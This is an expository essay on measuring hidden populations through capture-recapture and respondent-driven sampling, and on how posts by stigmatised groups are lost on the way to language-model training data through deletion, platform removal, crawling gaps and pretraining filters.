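| Mbarara, women | 150 | 203 | 16 | 1,904 | 16 | 1,904 |
| Mukono, women | 150 | 242 | 113 | 322 | 116 | 313 |
| Jinja, men | 81 | 95 | 7 | 1,100 | 17 | 453 |
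| Gulu, men | 102 | 153 | 87 | 180 | 88 | 178 |

In Tororo the estimate changes more than fivefold depending on whether recaptures include 13 women who recognised the mirror but did not have it with them. Apodaca and colleagues suggest that these women may have lost or sold it. Without them there were only three recaptures, and the 95 percent interval ran from 0 to 6,005. The researchers preferred the stricter definition overall because it brought the figures for men closer to global estimates. That is a reasonable way to choose, but it means the choice of estimate depended partly on an outside belief about the answer.

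The steadier figures are also doubtful. In Mukono the interval for sex workers was 300 to 343, which looks precise. But two people did the second round there, and one found 109 of the 113 women who could show a mirror, while the other found 4 or 5 (the published counts differ by one). In Mbarara one person found all 16 and the other found none. Such uneven results would be very unlikely if everyone in a town had been equally likely to be met. Perhaps one person in Mukono went back to the places where the gifts had been handed out and the other did not. A confidence interval is calculated as if the method's assumptions hold, so it does not widen when they fail.

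Apodaca and colleagues expect their figures to be too low everywhere, because visible people are easier to find. Their distributors went to meeting places, so they would have missed women who work from home and men who meet partners through apps. These people avoid every list, and other records may also contain the least information about them.

An imprecise head count can be good enough for estimating coverage error. An earlier survey of venues, which visited only three areas of each district, found 65 sex workers in Jinja. Apodaca and colleagues estimate that the town has 802. A dataset containing only those 65 women would be missing 92 percent of the group, or 96 percent if the true number were double the estimate. With a 40-point difference between covered and missing women, the bias would be 37 points in the first case and 38 in the second. When records hold only a small part of a group,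 nearly all the uncertainty about the bias comes from p_c − p_m, the difference between the people on record and the rest. A head count can't measure that difference, so estimating it requires answers from people who are not on record. The main method for reaching them is respondent-driven sampling, in which members recruit one another.

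## Respondent-driven sampling

A respondent-driven survey of people who inject drugs might begin in a rented shopfront with half a dozen people the researchers already know, called seeds. Each seed answers a questionnaire, receives a payment, and leaves with a few numbered coupons, usually three, to give to other people who inject. Anyone who comes in with a coupon is interviewed, paid, and given coupons in the same way, and the person who recruited them earns a bonus. The seeds' recruits make up the first wave, the people they recruit the second, and so on until the sample reaches its planned size.

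Heckathorn proposed this procedure in 1997. Salganik and Heckathorn, in *Sampling and Estimation in Hidden Populations Using Respondent-Driven Sampling* (2004), then argued that the results can be treated as estimates for a whole population. Besides each participant's answers, their argument requires researchers to know the participant's degree (the number of other group members they know) and who recruited them, which researchers can look up from the coupon's number.

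Respondent-driven sampling does not require participants to name anyone. In some older designs, researchers asked each respondent to list other members of the population, then chose the next interviewees from that list at random. People who feared arrest or stigma withheld names, researchers often could not find the people they had chosen, and US rules protecting research subjects sometimes prohibited the procedure. Coupons avoid these problems because participants pass them to acquaintances themselves, and the researchers meet only those who decide to come in.

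The bonus gives participants a reason to persuade friends who would ignore a poster or a stranger. Money also tempts people to enrol twice or pretend to belong to the group. Many participants cannot or will not show an identity card, so survey teams have used body measurements to recognise repeat visitors and urine tests to confirm recent drug use.

Researchers also have to choose carefully how many coupons to give each participant. Recruitment stops if they give too few, because some people recruit nobody. If they give too many, the sample reaches its planned size within a few waves and consists largely of people close to the seeds. Long chains are better because they can reach parts of the network the researchers didn't know about.

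### Why well-connected members count for less

Snowball sampling, which sociologists have used since the 1950s, also relies on referrals. Researchers who use it often report the share of the sample with some trait as if it were the share of the population. This can mislead them because the sample depends on who was recruited first and because people with many friends are more likely to be invited. Respondent-driven sampling (RDS) recruits in much the same way, but it uses long referral chains to reduce the influence of the first recruits (the seeds) and adjusts for the number of contacts each person has (their degree).

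The correction comes from the mathematics of a random walk, in which one coupon moves through a network and each holder passes it to a randomly chosen contact. Someone with ten contacts can receive the coupon from more people than someone with two. In a network of three people, Ben knows Ana and Carla, who do not know each other. The coupon returns to Ben at every second step, so he holds it half the time. This matches his share of the network's total degree, which is two out of four.

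The same rule holds in any connected network where acquaintance is mutual. Let dᵢ be person i's degree and D the sum of everyone's degrees, and suppose that person i currently holds the coupon with probability dᵢ/D. Since i passes it to each contact with probability 1/dᵢ, the probability that it moves from i to any given contact is (dᵢ/D) × (1/dᵢ), or 1/D, which is the same for every tie. Person j can receive the coupon along dⱼ ties, so j holds it next with probability dⱼ/D. Once the probabilities are proportional to degree, they stay that way. Salganik and Heckathorn showed that they also approach these values from any choice of seeds if the network is connected and contains at least three people who all know one another.

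If people enter a sample in proportion to their degree, an analyst can correct for this by dividing by degree. Volz and Heckathorn published the best-known estimator of this kind in 2008:

estimated share = Σ(xᵢ/dᵢ) / Σ(1/dᵢ)

Here xᵢ is 1 if participant i has the trait and 0 if not, and both sums run over the participants. Suppose that two participants have the trait and know ten other members each, while two others lack it and know two members each. The raw share is 50 percent. The top of the formula is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 and the bottom is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.2, so the weighted share is about 17 percent. This matches a population in which one person in six has the trait and ten contacts, and the other five have two contacts each. The five together have as many contacts as the one, so a random walk would produce an evenly split sample.

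The estimate is sensitive to errors in the lowest reported degrees. If the two participants who reported two contacts really had four, the weighted share would be 29 percent. If all participants misreport by the same proportion, the error cancels out of the formula.

Salganik and Heckathorn's estimator instead uses the recruitments between two groups. Suppose that members of group A have four contacts on average, a quarter of them in group B, and members of B have three, half of them in A. Members of A then average one tie to B, and members of B average 1.5 ties to A. The total number of ties between the groups is the same counted from either side, so there must be 1.5 times as many As as Bs, and A makes up 60 percent of the population.

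### The assumptions

These calculations depend on conditions that researchers can seldom verify in a hidden population. Goel and Salganik (2010), in *Assessing respondent-driven sampling*, and Visokay, Boudreau and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Recruitment Driven Sampling*, give slightly different lists. Together they come to this:

- Ties are mutual, so that if Ana could recruit Ben, Ben could also recruit Ana.
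- A chain of acquaintances links every member to every other. Salganik and Heckathorn warn that the method does not suit tax evaders, who have little contact with one another.
- Participants choose at random among their contacts. In a Brazilian survey of men who have sex with men, participants tended to recruit those they thought took more risks, believing that those men most needed an HIV test.
- Participants report their degree accurately.
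- Everyone who receives an invitation takes part, and the number of people a participant recruits does not depend on the participant's traits. Among jazz musicians in New York, women recruited over 60 percent more people than men did.
- The same person can enter the sample more than once, as a random walk can return to the same place. Real surveys forbid this, which makes little difference as long as the sample is a small part of the group.
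- Chains continue for enough waves, typically six or more, for the influence of the seeds to fade.

Random recruitment is perhaps the least realistic of these assumptions. Visokay and colleagues point out that even official field manuals do not tell participants to recruit at random. The manuals suggest rules of thumb, such as choosing peers who do not know one another, which make the choice non-random.

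### A union list of jazz musicians

Researchers who want to avoid these assumptions often sample from an institution's list, but the people on it can differ greatly from those who are not. Salganik and Heckathorn cite a 1987 study in San Francisco which found that people who injected drugs outside treatment programmes were twice as likely to have HIV as those in treatment. For a fuller comparison, they used two samples of jazz musicians, who have no reason to hide but no complete list of members. One sample was drawn at random from the musicians' union and the other through RDS.

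| City and characteristic | Union sample | RDS sample, unweighted | RDS sample, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco: number of people | 237 | 221 | 221 |
| Work played on the radio | 81.6% | 48.7% | 31.4% |
| Women | 21.9% | 14.5% | 11.1% |
| Perform only solo | 15.0% | 9.2% | 21.0% |
| Union members | 100% | 11.2% | 4.0% |
| New York: number of people | 415 | 251 | 251 |
| Work played on the radio | 79.6% | 81.6% | 74.9% |
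| Women | 16.1% | 26.8% | 23.7% |
| Perform only solo | 19.9% | 8.8% | 11.6% |
| Union members | 100% | 39.6% | 25.4% |

Four in five jazz musicians on the union's San Francisco list had been on the radio, but the weighted RDS estimate for all the city's jazz musicians is less than one in three. In New York the two figures differ by only five points. The union list omitted an estimated 96 percent of musicians in San Francisco and 75 percent in New York, so the missing share alone does not explain the contrast. By the coverage formula, the share with airplay was about 52 percentage points higher among members than non-members in San Francisco, but only about 6 points higher in New York. An organisation that found the list adequate in New York would therefore have been badly wrong to rely on it in San Francisco.

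The weighted figures are also estimates, and nobody has a census of jazz musicians to check them against. Weighting lowered San Francisco's airplay figure by 17 points, so the result depends heavily on how accurately the musicians counted their colleagues.

### Simulations on known networks

Goel and Salganik tested the method on 85 networks in which they knew every tie and every person's traits. One came from Project 90, a study in Colorado Springs that began in 1987 and mapped 4,430 people at high risk of HIV, mainly sex workers, people who injected drugs, and their partners. Many of them belonged to hidden populations. The other 84 came from the Add Health survey and were friendship networks of US school students, who were not a hidden population.

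The researchers simulated 10,000 surveys on each network. Every survey started from ten seeds, let each participant recruit up to three others and stopped at 500 people. The simulated participants behaved as the theory requires, choosing contacts at random, never refusing and reporting their degree correctly. Under these ideal conditions, the estimates were almost exactly right on average but varied widely from survey to survey.

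The usual measure of this variation is the design effect, which is the variance of an estimate under the sampling design used divided by its variance under a simple random sample of the same size. Dividing the number of participants by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Across 13 traits in Project 90, the median design effect was 11.0, with a range of 5.7 to 58.3. Across the schools, the median was 5.9. At a design effect of 11, 500 interviews give an estimate about as precise as 45 interviews with randomly chosen people.

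Unlike coverage error, this variation comes from chance, so a larger sample would reduce it. But estimating Project 90's 17 percent unemployment rate to within five points would take about 2,300 people, roughly five times as many as nearly all RDS surveys had recruited.

The variation is large because people tend to resemble their friends. If a recruitment chain enters a group that shares a trait, several of the next recruits will probably share it too, so each interview adds less information than an interview with a randomly chosen person. Researchers had not allowed for this much variation, and in a review of 91 RDS surveys, all the planners had assumed a design effect below 2.5. The standard 95 percent confidence intervals were also much too narrow. For the median trait, they contained the true value 52 percent of the time in Project 90 and 62 percent of the time in the schools.

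The simulations may have exaggerated the problem by letting the same person take part repeatedly. In a school of 753 students, the median size, a sample of 500 must include many repeats, which add no information. But if repeats were the main cause of the problem, design effects should have been much larger in small schools, and they were almost unrelated to school size. Goel and Salganik think real surveys probably do worse than their simulations, because real participants do not follow the assumptions.

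Weighting by degree often made little difference. In the schools, the typical error was about 2.6 percentage points with weights and 2.5 without. Weights can only help if the trait is related to degree, and most traits were not. In Project 90, weighting helped considerably with being a sex worker, dealing drugs and being unemployed, but the design effects for these traits were still above 10.

At a design effect of 5.9, the sample of 221 jazz musicians in San Francisco is about as precise as a simple random sample of 37, which gives the airplay estimate a margin of error of about 15 points. The union figure is still far outside that margin. The union sample had more women than the RDS estimate in San Francisco and fewer in New York, but at this design effect chance could explain either difference.

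### A test in Ugandan villages

Simulations cannot show how people really use their coupons. To find out, McCreesh, Frost and colleagues ran a survey, reported in *Evaluation of Respondent-Driven Sampling* (2012), in 25 villages in rural Uganda where other researchers already visited every household each year. The target population was the 2,402 men those researchers had recorded as heads of households. The true figures were available because these men were not hiding. The team started from ten seeds, paid with soap, salt or school books worth about a dollar, and recruited 927 men in 54 days.

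The unweighted sample resembled the population in most respects but underrepresented young and better-off men. Men under 30 made up 22 percent of the population but 14 percent of the sample. Weighting did not help. It brought only 31 to 37 percent of the estimates closer to the truth, and only 50 to 74 percent of the 95 percent intervals contained the true value, depending on the estimator and the sample size. For example, men aged 50 and over made up 30 percent of the population and 37 percent of the sample, and weighting raised the estimate to 39 percent.

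The weights failed because the missing men did not have markedly fewer acquaintances than the others. McCreesh, Copas and colleagues (2013) found two other reasons for their absence by asking returning recruiters whom they had offered coupons. Young men had received fewer offers. Villagers explained in interviews that they did not regard an unmarried man as the head of a household, even if he met the researchers' definition. Richer men who received an offer were less likely to turn up, probably because a bar of soap meant less to them. Of those offered a coupon, 69 percent of the wealthiest group took part, compared with 85 percent of the poorest.

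McCreesh, Copas and colleagues then gave more weight to the kinds of men who had often stayed away after an offer. This reduced the error in the estimates of wealth by 38 percent but hardly changed the estimates of age, sexual activity or HIV status. The method also relies on recruiters to describe the people they approached, so it can only use characteristics that the recruiters know.

This was a single survey of well-connected men who had nothing to fear from being identified, so its success in finding a broadly typical sample may not carry over to hidden populations. Its failures are more likely to carry over, because in those populations, too, people disagree with researchers about who belongs to the group, and small payments attract the poor more than the rich.

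### A survey in Kampala that arrests interrupted

In *HIV Infection among Men Who Have Sex with Men in Kampala, Uganda*, Hladik, Barker and colleagues (2012) used RDS to survey men who risked prosecution for having sex with men. Of the participants, 39 percent had suffered abuse for it. The researchers recorded no names and took consent verbally. To recognise returning participants, they scanned fingerprints and converted them to codes without storing the images. They also surveyed four other groups in the same office, so that being seen entering it did not reveal which group a man belonged to. Most participants answered the main questionnaire privately, using a computer that played the questions aloud.

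Recruitment began in May 2008 with eight seeds. In June the police arrested three activists at an international HIV meeting in the city, and recruitment fell sharply. It recovered in August, then fell again in September after arrests of men accused of being gay. The researchers added six seeds and raised the number of coupons per person from two to as many as six, but recruitment stayed low until they stopped in March 2009. They had issued 1,706 coupons, of which 455 came back, and had surveyed 300 men, half their target of 600.

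Even so, they reached many men whom medical records would have missed. An estimated 57 percent of the men had never had an HIV test, so a dataset built from testing clinics would have contained fewer than half of the men. Estimated HIV prevalence among these men was 13.7 percent, compared with 4.5 percent among men in Kampala generally.

The strength of that comparison depends on the design effect. Hladik and colleagues had planned for a design effect of 2 and calculated one of 2.3 from their data, which gave an interval of 7.9 to 20.1 percent. They acknowledged that the true design effect might be much larger. At 5.9, the median in the school simulations, the sample of 300 men would be about as precise as a simple random sample of 51, and the interval would run from roughly 4 to 23 percent, just including the figure for men in general.

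The arrests may also have changed who took part, and the data cannot show how. Men who came in October accepted a greater risk than those who came in May. Hladik and colleagues note that the estimated prevalence had settled after two waves, which suggests that the choice of seeds no longer influenced it. But an estimate can also settle when recruitment stays within one circle of acquaintances and never reaches another.

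### Statistical repairs

Several statisticians have tried to replace the least realistic assumptions. Gile (2010), in *Improved Inference for Respondent-Driven Sampling Data with Application to HIV Prevalence Estimation*, accounted for the rule that people may take part only once. Suppose that 500 of a group's 525 members join a survey. Nearly everyone is in the sample, however many contacts they have, so weighting a person with two contacts five times as heavily as a person with ten would create bias instead of removing it.

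Gile's method, successive sampling, treats recruitment as a series of draws without replacement, in which each remaining person's chance of being drawn is proportional to their degree. It starts with a guess at how many members have each degree, simulates many such samples, and counts how often people of each degree enter them. It then uses those frequencies to improve the guess, and repeats this a few times. The resulting weights are nearly the same as Volz and Heckathorn's when the sample is a small part of the group, and are all equal when the sample includes everyone.

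In simulations where half or more of the group took part, successive sampling removed most of the bias that arises when infected people have more contacts than others. But the calculation requires the size of the group. For a survey of drug users in a Caribbean city, where nobody knew that size, Gile's estimate of HIV prevalence ranged from 6.2 percent if the city had 301 drug users to 9.6 percent if it had 6,000. Capture-recapture could provide an estimate of the size, but it might be as uncertain as those from the Ugandan towns. Successive sampling also does little to correct for badly chosen seeds. When every seed in the simulations was infected and infected people mostly knew other infected people, it was hardly more accurate than the older method.

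Other corrections deal with participants who prefer to recruit some contacts over others. *Inference from Multivariate Differential Recruitment in Respondent-Driven Sampling Data* (Reinoso, Acosta and colleagues, 2026) describes Beaudry and Gile's 2020 approach, which measures this preference with a number, φ. If φ is 3, a participant is three times as likely to recruit a given contact who attends a clinic as one who does not. The analyst estimates φ by comparing the people whom participants recruited with all the people they could have recruited.

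A member's chance of selection is then no longer proportional to degree. For someone with a contacts who attend the clinic and b who do not, it is proportional to φa + b, multiplied again by φ if the person attends the clinic. Suppose φ is 3 and two people each have four contacts at the clinic and six elsewhere. The value is 3 × (3 × 4 + 6), or 54, for the one who attends and 18 for the one who does not. Weighting by degree would give them equal weight, whereas this correction gives the non-attender three times the weight of the attender.

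Reinoso and colleagues extend the model to several preferences at once, including continuous ones such as a difference in age. All these corrections require participants to describe their contacts, though not to name them. A man may know which of his friends attend a clinic, but he is less likely to know which have HIV or would lie to a doctor. The corrections also cover only the preferences the researchers asked about.

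### Letting the researcher choose

Visokay and colleagues ask each participant for a list of contacts and draw the next interviewees from it at random, so participants don't choose whom to recruit. They tried this by telephone during the COVID-19 pandemic with garment workers in Bangladesh, who were hard to visit but not a hidden population. Participants received 10 taka, about 12 US cents, for each fellow worker's number they shared from their recent calls. The researchers called randomly chosen contacts of some participants. For the others, they called mainly the contacts the participant felt most comfortable referring.

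They compared the results with a 2017 survey of 1,500 garment workers that had selected households systematically. They calculated the intervals with the tree bootstrap, a newer method that repeatedly resamples the recruitment chains and so allows for the resemblance between recruiters and recruits. These intervals contained the 2017 figure for five of six characteristics with random selection and for four with preferred contacts. Random selection also had a smaller average error, though not for every characteristic. The older intervals contained the 2017 figure for only one characteristic with random selection and none with preferred contacts, so the choice of interval affected coverage more than random selection did. The evidence is limited because the comparison covers only six characteristics and the benchmark was three years old.

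The results cover only men, because the women's recruitment chains kept dying out. Women often had less freedom to use a phone and fewer friendships with colleagues outside work. Some also seem to have been protecting other workers. One woman told the interviewers, "I know other workers, but I don't want to create problems for them."

Visokay and colleagues do not recommend the method for stigmatised groups, and her answer helps to explain why. To choose contacts at random, researchers first need a list of their names or numbers, which is the sampling frame that a hidden population lacks. Sex workers or people who use drugs would have good reason to leave friends off such a list. If they did give complete lists, anyone who stole or seized the researchers' files could find people who had never agreed to take part. Coupons are safer because members choose whom to recruit, but this also means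 that researchers cannot make the choice random.

### Who stays out of reach

None of these corrections can include people whom no coupon can reach. A woman who injects drugs alone and has told nobody has a degree of zero. No other member can recruit her, and weighting cannot make up for her absence because the formula would divide by zero. A small circle of friends who know no one outside it will also be missing unless one of them is a seed. Hladik and colleagues could not rule out such separate networks in Kampala.

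Other members have contacts but do not trust them, or do not trust the researchers. Someone who receives a coupon may suspect a trap, or may fear that accepting it will confirm a rumour. In the Brazilian survey, some men refused to take part because it would disclose their sexual orientation. In Kampala, almost three-quarters of the coupons never came back. Some men probably refused them, and some participants probably never handed them out, but nobody knows how often each happened. Some men who did come to the office may have been too afraid to tell the screener that they had sex with men, so the staff would have turned them away as ineligible.

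The Ugandan village survey gives a rare measure of how far reluctance carries over from one kind of record to another. In figures published by McCreesh, Copas and colleagues, 53 percent of the men who had taken part in the villages' latest regular health survey also joined the RDS survey, compared with 21 percent of the men who had not. The men who had not taken part received fewer coupons and were less likely to come in when they received one. Some may have been away from home rather than reluctant. But if the same pattern holds among people who avoid clinics out of fear, a peer-recruited sample will underrepresent the people most likely to be missing from clinic files.

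Gile describes a survey in the Caribbean city for which researchers wanted to interview 300 men who have sex with men. Coupons stopped coming back at 270, and the team could find no one else to recruit. A common rule of thumb puts such men at 1 to 3 percent of a city's population, or roughly 1,400 to 4,300 here. If that is right, at least 80 percent of them were unconnected to the men in the survey or unwilling to take part. Without assumptions about those absent men, the possible range for the share of the whole group with any given trait would be at least 80 percentage points wide, however well the 270 represented the men the coupons could reach.

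## How text by hidden groups fails to reach the training corpus

Survey researchers can use coupons to recruit members of a hidden group, but developers build a training corpus from text that people wrote for other reasons. Suppose a clinic turns away a woman who has no legal status. Her account can reach a language model only if she writes it down, posts it publicly, keeps some sign in it that she is undocumented, and doesn't delete it before a crawler copies the page. The platform also has to leave the post up, and the developer's filters have to let it through.

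Some of these losses happen because she chooses to withhold text, and others because of companies she may never have dealt with. A developer can replace a filter, but can recover what she withheld only if her situation becomes safer or someone overrides her choice.

| Where the text is lost | Who usually decides | What could recover it |
|---|---|---|
| Never written | The person | Less danger, or a safe way of asking her |
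| Written in a private or closed channel | The person | Her consent |
| Posted without any sign of membership | The person | Her consent to say who she is |
| Deleted by its author | The person | An old copy, used against her wishes |
| Removed by a platform | The platform, sometimes under legal pressure | Different laws or platform rules |
| Not crawled | The site's owner or the crawler's operator | Wider crawling |
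| Dropped by a pretraining filter | The AI developer | A different filter |

The losses at each stage multiply. Suppose a tenth of a group's members write about some experience, a fifth of those accounts are public, and half of the public ones reveal the writer's membership. If platforms, crawlers and filters together let half of those through, the corpus receives 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 of the possible accounts, or 5 in every 1,000. If they let all of them through, it would receive 10 in every 1,000.

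### Silence, private messages and deletion

*Transient Non-Use* (Leuenberger, Rajendran and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 32 migrants in El Paso, Texas, conducted between February and May 2025. Most came from Venezuela and had been in the United States for three years or less. Their legal status varied, but the researchers removed references to it from the transcripts, so readers cannot compare participants by status.

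Several participants had crossed the border undetected to stay out of government files, an example of what Brayne calls system avoidance. One was glad not to have used the government's appointment app because it "would put me in more systems." Another still posted opinions online but worded them to avoid sounding critical of President Trump or Elon Musk, in case an immigration officer later found them. A crawler could copy those comments, but a model trained on them would learn a milder opinion than the writer holds.

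Participants said they kept in touch with their families through WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger, where web crawlers cannot read their messages. These messages were also often untrue. One participant told relatives about staying in a luxury hotel, and several others hid where they were or how badly things were going. A developer who obtained the messages would therefore get a false picture of how these people live.

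Many participants deleted contacts and messages as they approached a border. One group erased everything on their phones because they had heard that Mexican immigration officers would search them. Another participant was more afraid of kidnappers, who might see a message to a US number and conclude that the family could pay a ransom. These messages were private, so deleting them removed nothing from any web corpus. The interviews contain little evidence on how often migrants delete public posts.

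Some of the silence was involuntary, because thieves stole phones, rivers ruined them, and US officials barred people from using them in custody. Among participants who had settled in the United States, only a few described avoiding an online presence, and two said they had stopped taking precautions because they wanted to live normally. The interviews help explain why people hold back, but they can't be used to estimate how common this is, since the researchers spoke to only 32 volunteers, whom they found through flyers and aid organisations.

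Deleting a public post keeps it out of a web archive only if the author does so before the crawler copies it. Common Crawl, the archive where many developers get their web text, publishes a new snapshot roughly every month. A post that its crawler copied in April remains in the April snapshot even if the author takes it down in May.

Writers can also remove identifying details from a post and still publish it. In *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure* (2026), participants who were not members of a hidden group described what a fictional person would do after seeing an AI estimate of how identifiable a draft post made them. Some said the person would remove the revealing details. Nine said the person would post the draft unchanged, in one case because about 20 percent of the population fitted the description. For an undocumented patient, the revealing detail may be her legal status. If she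 leaves it out, a model can still learn from her post that the clinic was unfriendly, but not that it was unfriendly to undocumented people. Nobody can count such posts because they look like everyone else's.

### When platforms remove the text

Some hidden groups write a great deal in public. *Community Under Surveillance* (Barakat and Redmiles, 2022) analysed 4,000 posts and 25,851 comments from four months on a public forum where sex workers support one another. The forum's users relied on moderation to stay safe. Text like this can reach a corpus only while the site stays open and the moderators consider it safe to leave the pages public.

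In 2018 the United States passed the FOSTA-SESTA laws, which narrowed websites' legal protection for what their users post. *Difficult to Just Exist* (Davisson and Alati, 2024) reports that many sites then closed forums that sex workers used. Some platforms also banned sex workers or "shadow banned" them, hiding their posts from other users without saying so. In its *impact report FOSTA SESTA* (2025), Fight for the Future, a group that campaigns against the laws, blames them for pushing platforms to censor too much. The report also notes that the Justice Department seized Backpage, a large advertising site, at about the same time and prosecuted its operators under other laws, so FOSTA-SESTA was not responsible for every closure.

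Reason (2024) reported that 78.2 percent of respondents to a survey of sex workers, or 344 people, had lost access to at least one platform. That figure overstates the loss of text because it includes payment processors and dating apps. Social media, where a ban is most likely to erase public writing, accounted for 32 percent. The survey counted lost accounts rather than lost posts, so even 32 percent is only a rough guide to how much text was lost.

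Removal by a platform can also lead people to silence themselves. *Meta Is Deleting Queer and Sex Worker Accounts*, an undated statement by the campaign group English Collective of Prostitutes, describes people losing years of writing and contacts overnight, then withholding safety information or leaving the internet altogether, but it gives no figures. If the statement is accurate, some of these writers would stay away even if the platform reversed its policy, much as some families kept avoiding Medicaid after the government withdrew the rule that had frightened them.

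### What crawlers miss

Crawlers miss pages behind a login, which is partly why members of closed forums feel safe there. Crawlers also cover some countries much better than others. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) studied C4, a corpus of English web pages that Google researchers made from the April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot. In a sample of 175,000 addresses, servers in the United States hosted 51.3 percent. India had only 3.4 percent as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03 percent, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Server location is a poor guide to where a writer lives, since many sites rent space abroad. Most Indian and Nigerian writers are not hiding, but people in hidden groups there face this loss in addition to those that affect hidden groups elsewhere.

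### How pretraining filters work

A blocklist is the simplest filter. C4's developers discarded every page that contained any word on a list originally meant to keep offensive suggestions out of a search engine. The list included "sex" and "porn". If a woman called herself a sex worker in a post about a visit to the dentist, the filter would have removed the whole page. It would also have removed a public health researcher's page that used the term.

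Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist, using software trained on tweets and US census data to guess each document's dialect. The blocklist removed 42 percent of documents in African American English and 32 percent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 percent in White-aligned English. Speakers of African American and Hispanic-aligned English are underrepresented in web text, but they are not hidden groups.

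The blocklist was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. When the researchers read a sample of removed pages, 22 percent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of these pages were therefore the kind the blocklist was meant to remove, but it also removed discussions of marriage and medicine. These figures cover pages about gay people, regardless of who wrote them.

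Many later filters use a classifier that rewards resemblance to reference text. The developer collects pages considered good, such as Wikipedia articles, and an equal amount of ordinary web text. A simple version calculates

score = 1/(1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

where each x measures how much a page uses a particular word, and the program chooses b and the weights w so that reference pages score near 1 and ordinary pages near 0. Words that are more common in the reference text tend to get positive weights. The score contains no information about whether a page is true or whether the writer has lived through what it describes. If nobody in the reference text writes about buying heroin, a user's account of doing so has little in its vocabulary to raise its score. A related method trains a small language model on Wikipedia and removes pages whose next words that model predicts badly.

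*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten such quality and language filters on 10.3 million websites that had an "about" page. The researchers used that page to find out who ran each site, then applied the filters to another page from the same site. One classifier used pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted as its reference for quality. Keeping only the top-scoring tenth of all pages retained 43 percent of game developers' pages, while removing only the lowest-scoring tenth eliminated 31 percent of home inspectors' pages. The quality scores evidently depended partly on a page's subject.

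Most of the filters removed a larger share of organisations' pages than of individuals' pages. One widely used set of rules, for example, removed 28.3 percent of organisations' pages and 25.9 percent of individuals'. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who fears that filters keep police press releases and remove drug users' blogs. However, the individuals in this study had published descriptions of themselves, which people in hidden groups have good reason not to do.

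One language filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages associated with Eastern Asia as pages associated with Northern Europe, partly because some pages mixed English with another language. Such a filter may also remove a post in which a migrant switches between Spanish and English.

Toxicity classifiers are the third common kind of filter. Developers train a program on comments that people have labelled as abusive or acceptable, use it to estimate the probability that new text is abusive, and discard text that scores above a threshold. If someone quotes the insults a police officer shouted at her, a classifier may not distinguish her account from the officer's abuse, because both contain the same words.

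### Sixteen filters and African American Language

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 openly available corpora for African American Language, the rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans speak, using the same dialect software as Dodge and colleagues. Documents in the dialect made up between 0.0009 percent of a corpus restricted to educational pages and 0.18 percent of a lightly filtered one. In C4, removing the blocklist would have raised the share from 0.07 to 0.11 percent, an increase of more than half that would still have left the dialect very rare.

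Three native speakers who had studied linguistics then checked 1,054 C4 texts. They found features of African American Language in 44.7 percent of the texts to which the software gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23 percent of those to which it gave a probability of at least 0.9. Many of the misclassified texts were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The true share of African American Language is therefore probably well below the published one. The annotators also judged that 51 percent of the texts that did have such features were probably not written by native speakers.

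To test the filters, Deas and colleagues took documents from RedPajama-v2, a large pool of web text, that the software had labelled African American with a probability of at least 0.8. They added an equal number labelled White Mainstream English, their term for the variety associated with white Americans. They ran both sets through 16 filters, including language detectors, a toxicity classifier, classifiers trained on reference text, and large language models prompted to rate quality. Thirteen filters gave the African American documents lower average scores. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as reference text.

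The "13 of 16" result is less clear than it seems. It compares average scores, but the number of documents a developer would lose depends on the threshold. The White Mainstream English documents were also about 50 percent longer on average, and Lucy and colleagues had found that longer pages score higher on nearly all filters of this kind. The labels are a more serious problem. In C4, the annotators confirmed fewer than a third of the documents that the software had labelled with a probability above 0.8. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of the supposedly African American documents in the test were mislabelled, and some filters may have been right to give them low scores.

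A second test avoided the labelling problem by using text of known origin: 11,787 passages from recorded conversations with speakers of the dialect, 10,000 rap lyrics, and 50,000 tweets. The tweets were a partial exception, because software had selected them. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the conversations highest. Few such transcripts are on the web, so Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may affect representation more than filtering does. The test had no matching conversations in White Mainstream English, so it cannot show whether the filters treat the two varieties equally.

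### Filters and the people whom pages mention

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, measured how often filters remove mentions of different groups of people. They took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from the August 2024 Common Crawl snapshot, used software to find personal names, and matched them to Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. This gave about 128,000 mentions per sample. They sorted the mentions by gender and origin, using "post-colonial" for people from former colonies and minorities such as African Americans. The table gives the percentage of mentions that each of seven filters removed.

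| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hate speech word list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective toxicity classifier | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| fastText toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Profanity classifier | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Resemblance to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
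| Resemblance to pages linked from Reddit | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

The filters meant to catch harmful text usually removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men, although the differences for Perspective are negligible. Among Western women, the occupation these filters removed most was "pornographic actor", which was not among the five most common in the full samples. This is the closest either 2025 audit comes to covering sex workers, but it concerns only performers famous enough to have a database entry.

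Quality filters removed far more text than toxicity filters did, so a developer who worries only about toxicity filters may overlook the stage that removes most of the text. Quality filters also removed a larger share of mentions of men. They were a poor substitute for toxicity filters, since the Wikipedia classifier kept more than 90 percent of the sentences that other filters had flagged as harmful.

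Outsiders often cannot check which filters a company uses. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on language models and datasets and found that the reports for ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, did not mention filtering out harmful text before training. Newer reports tended to disclose less than those from a few years earlier.

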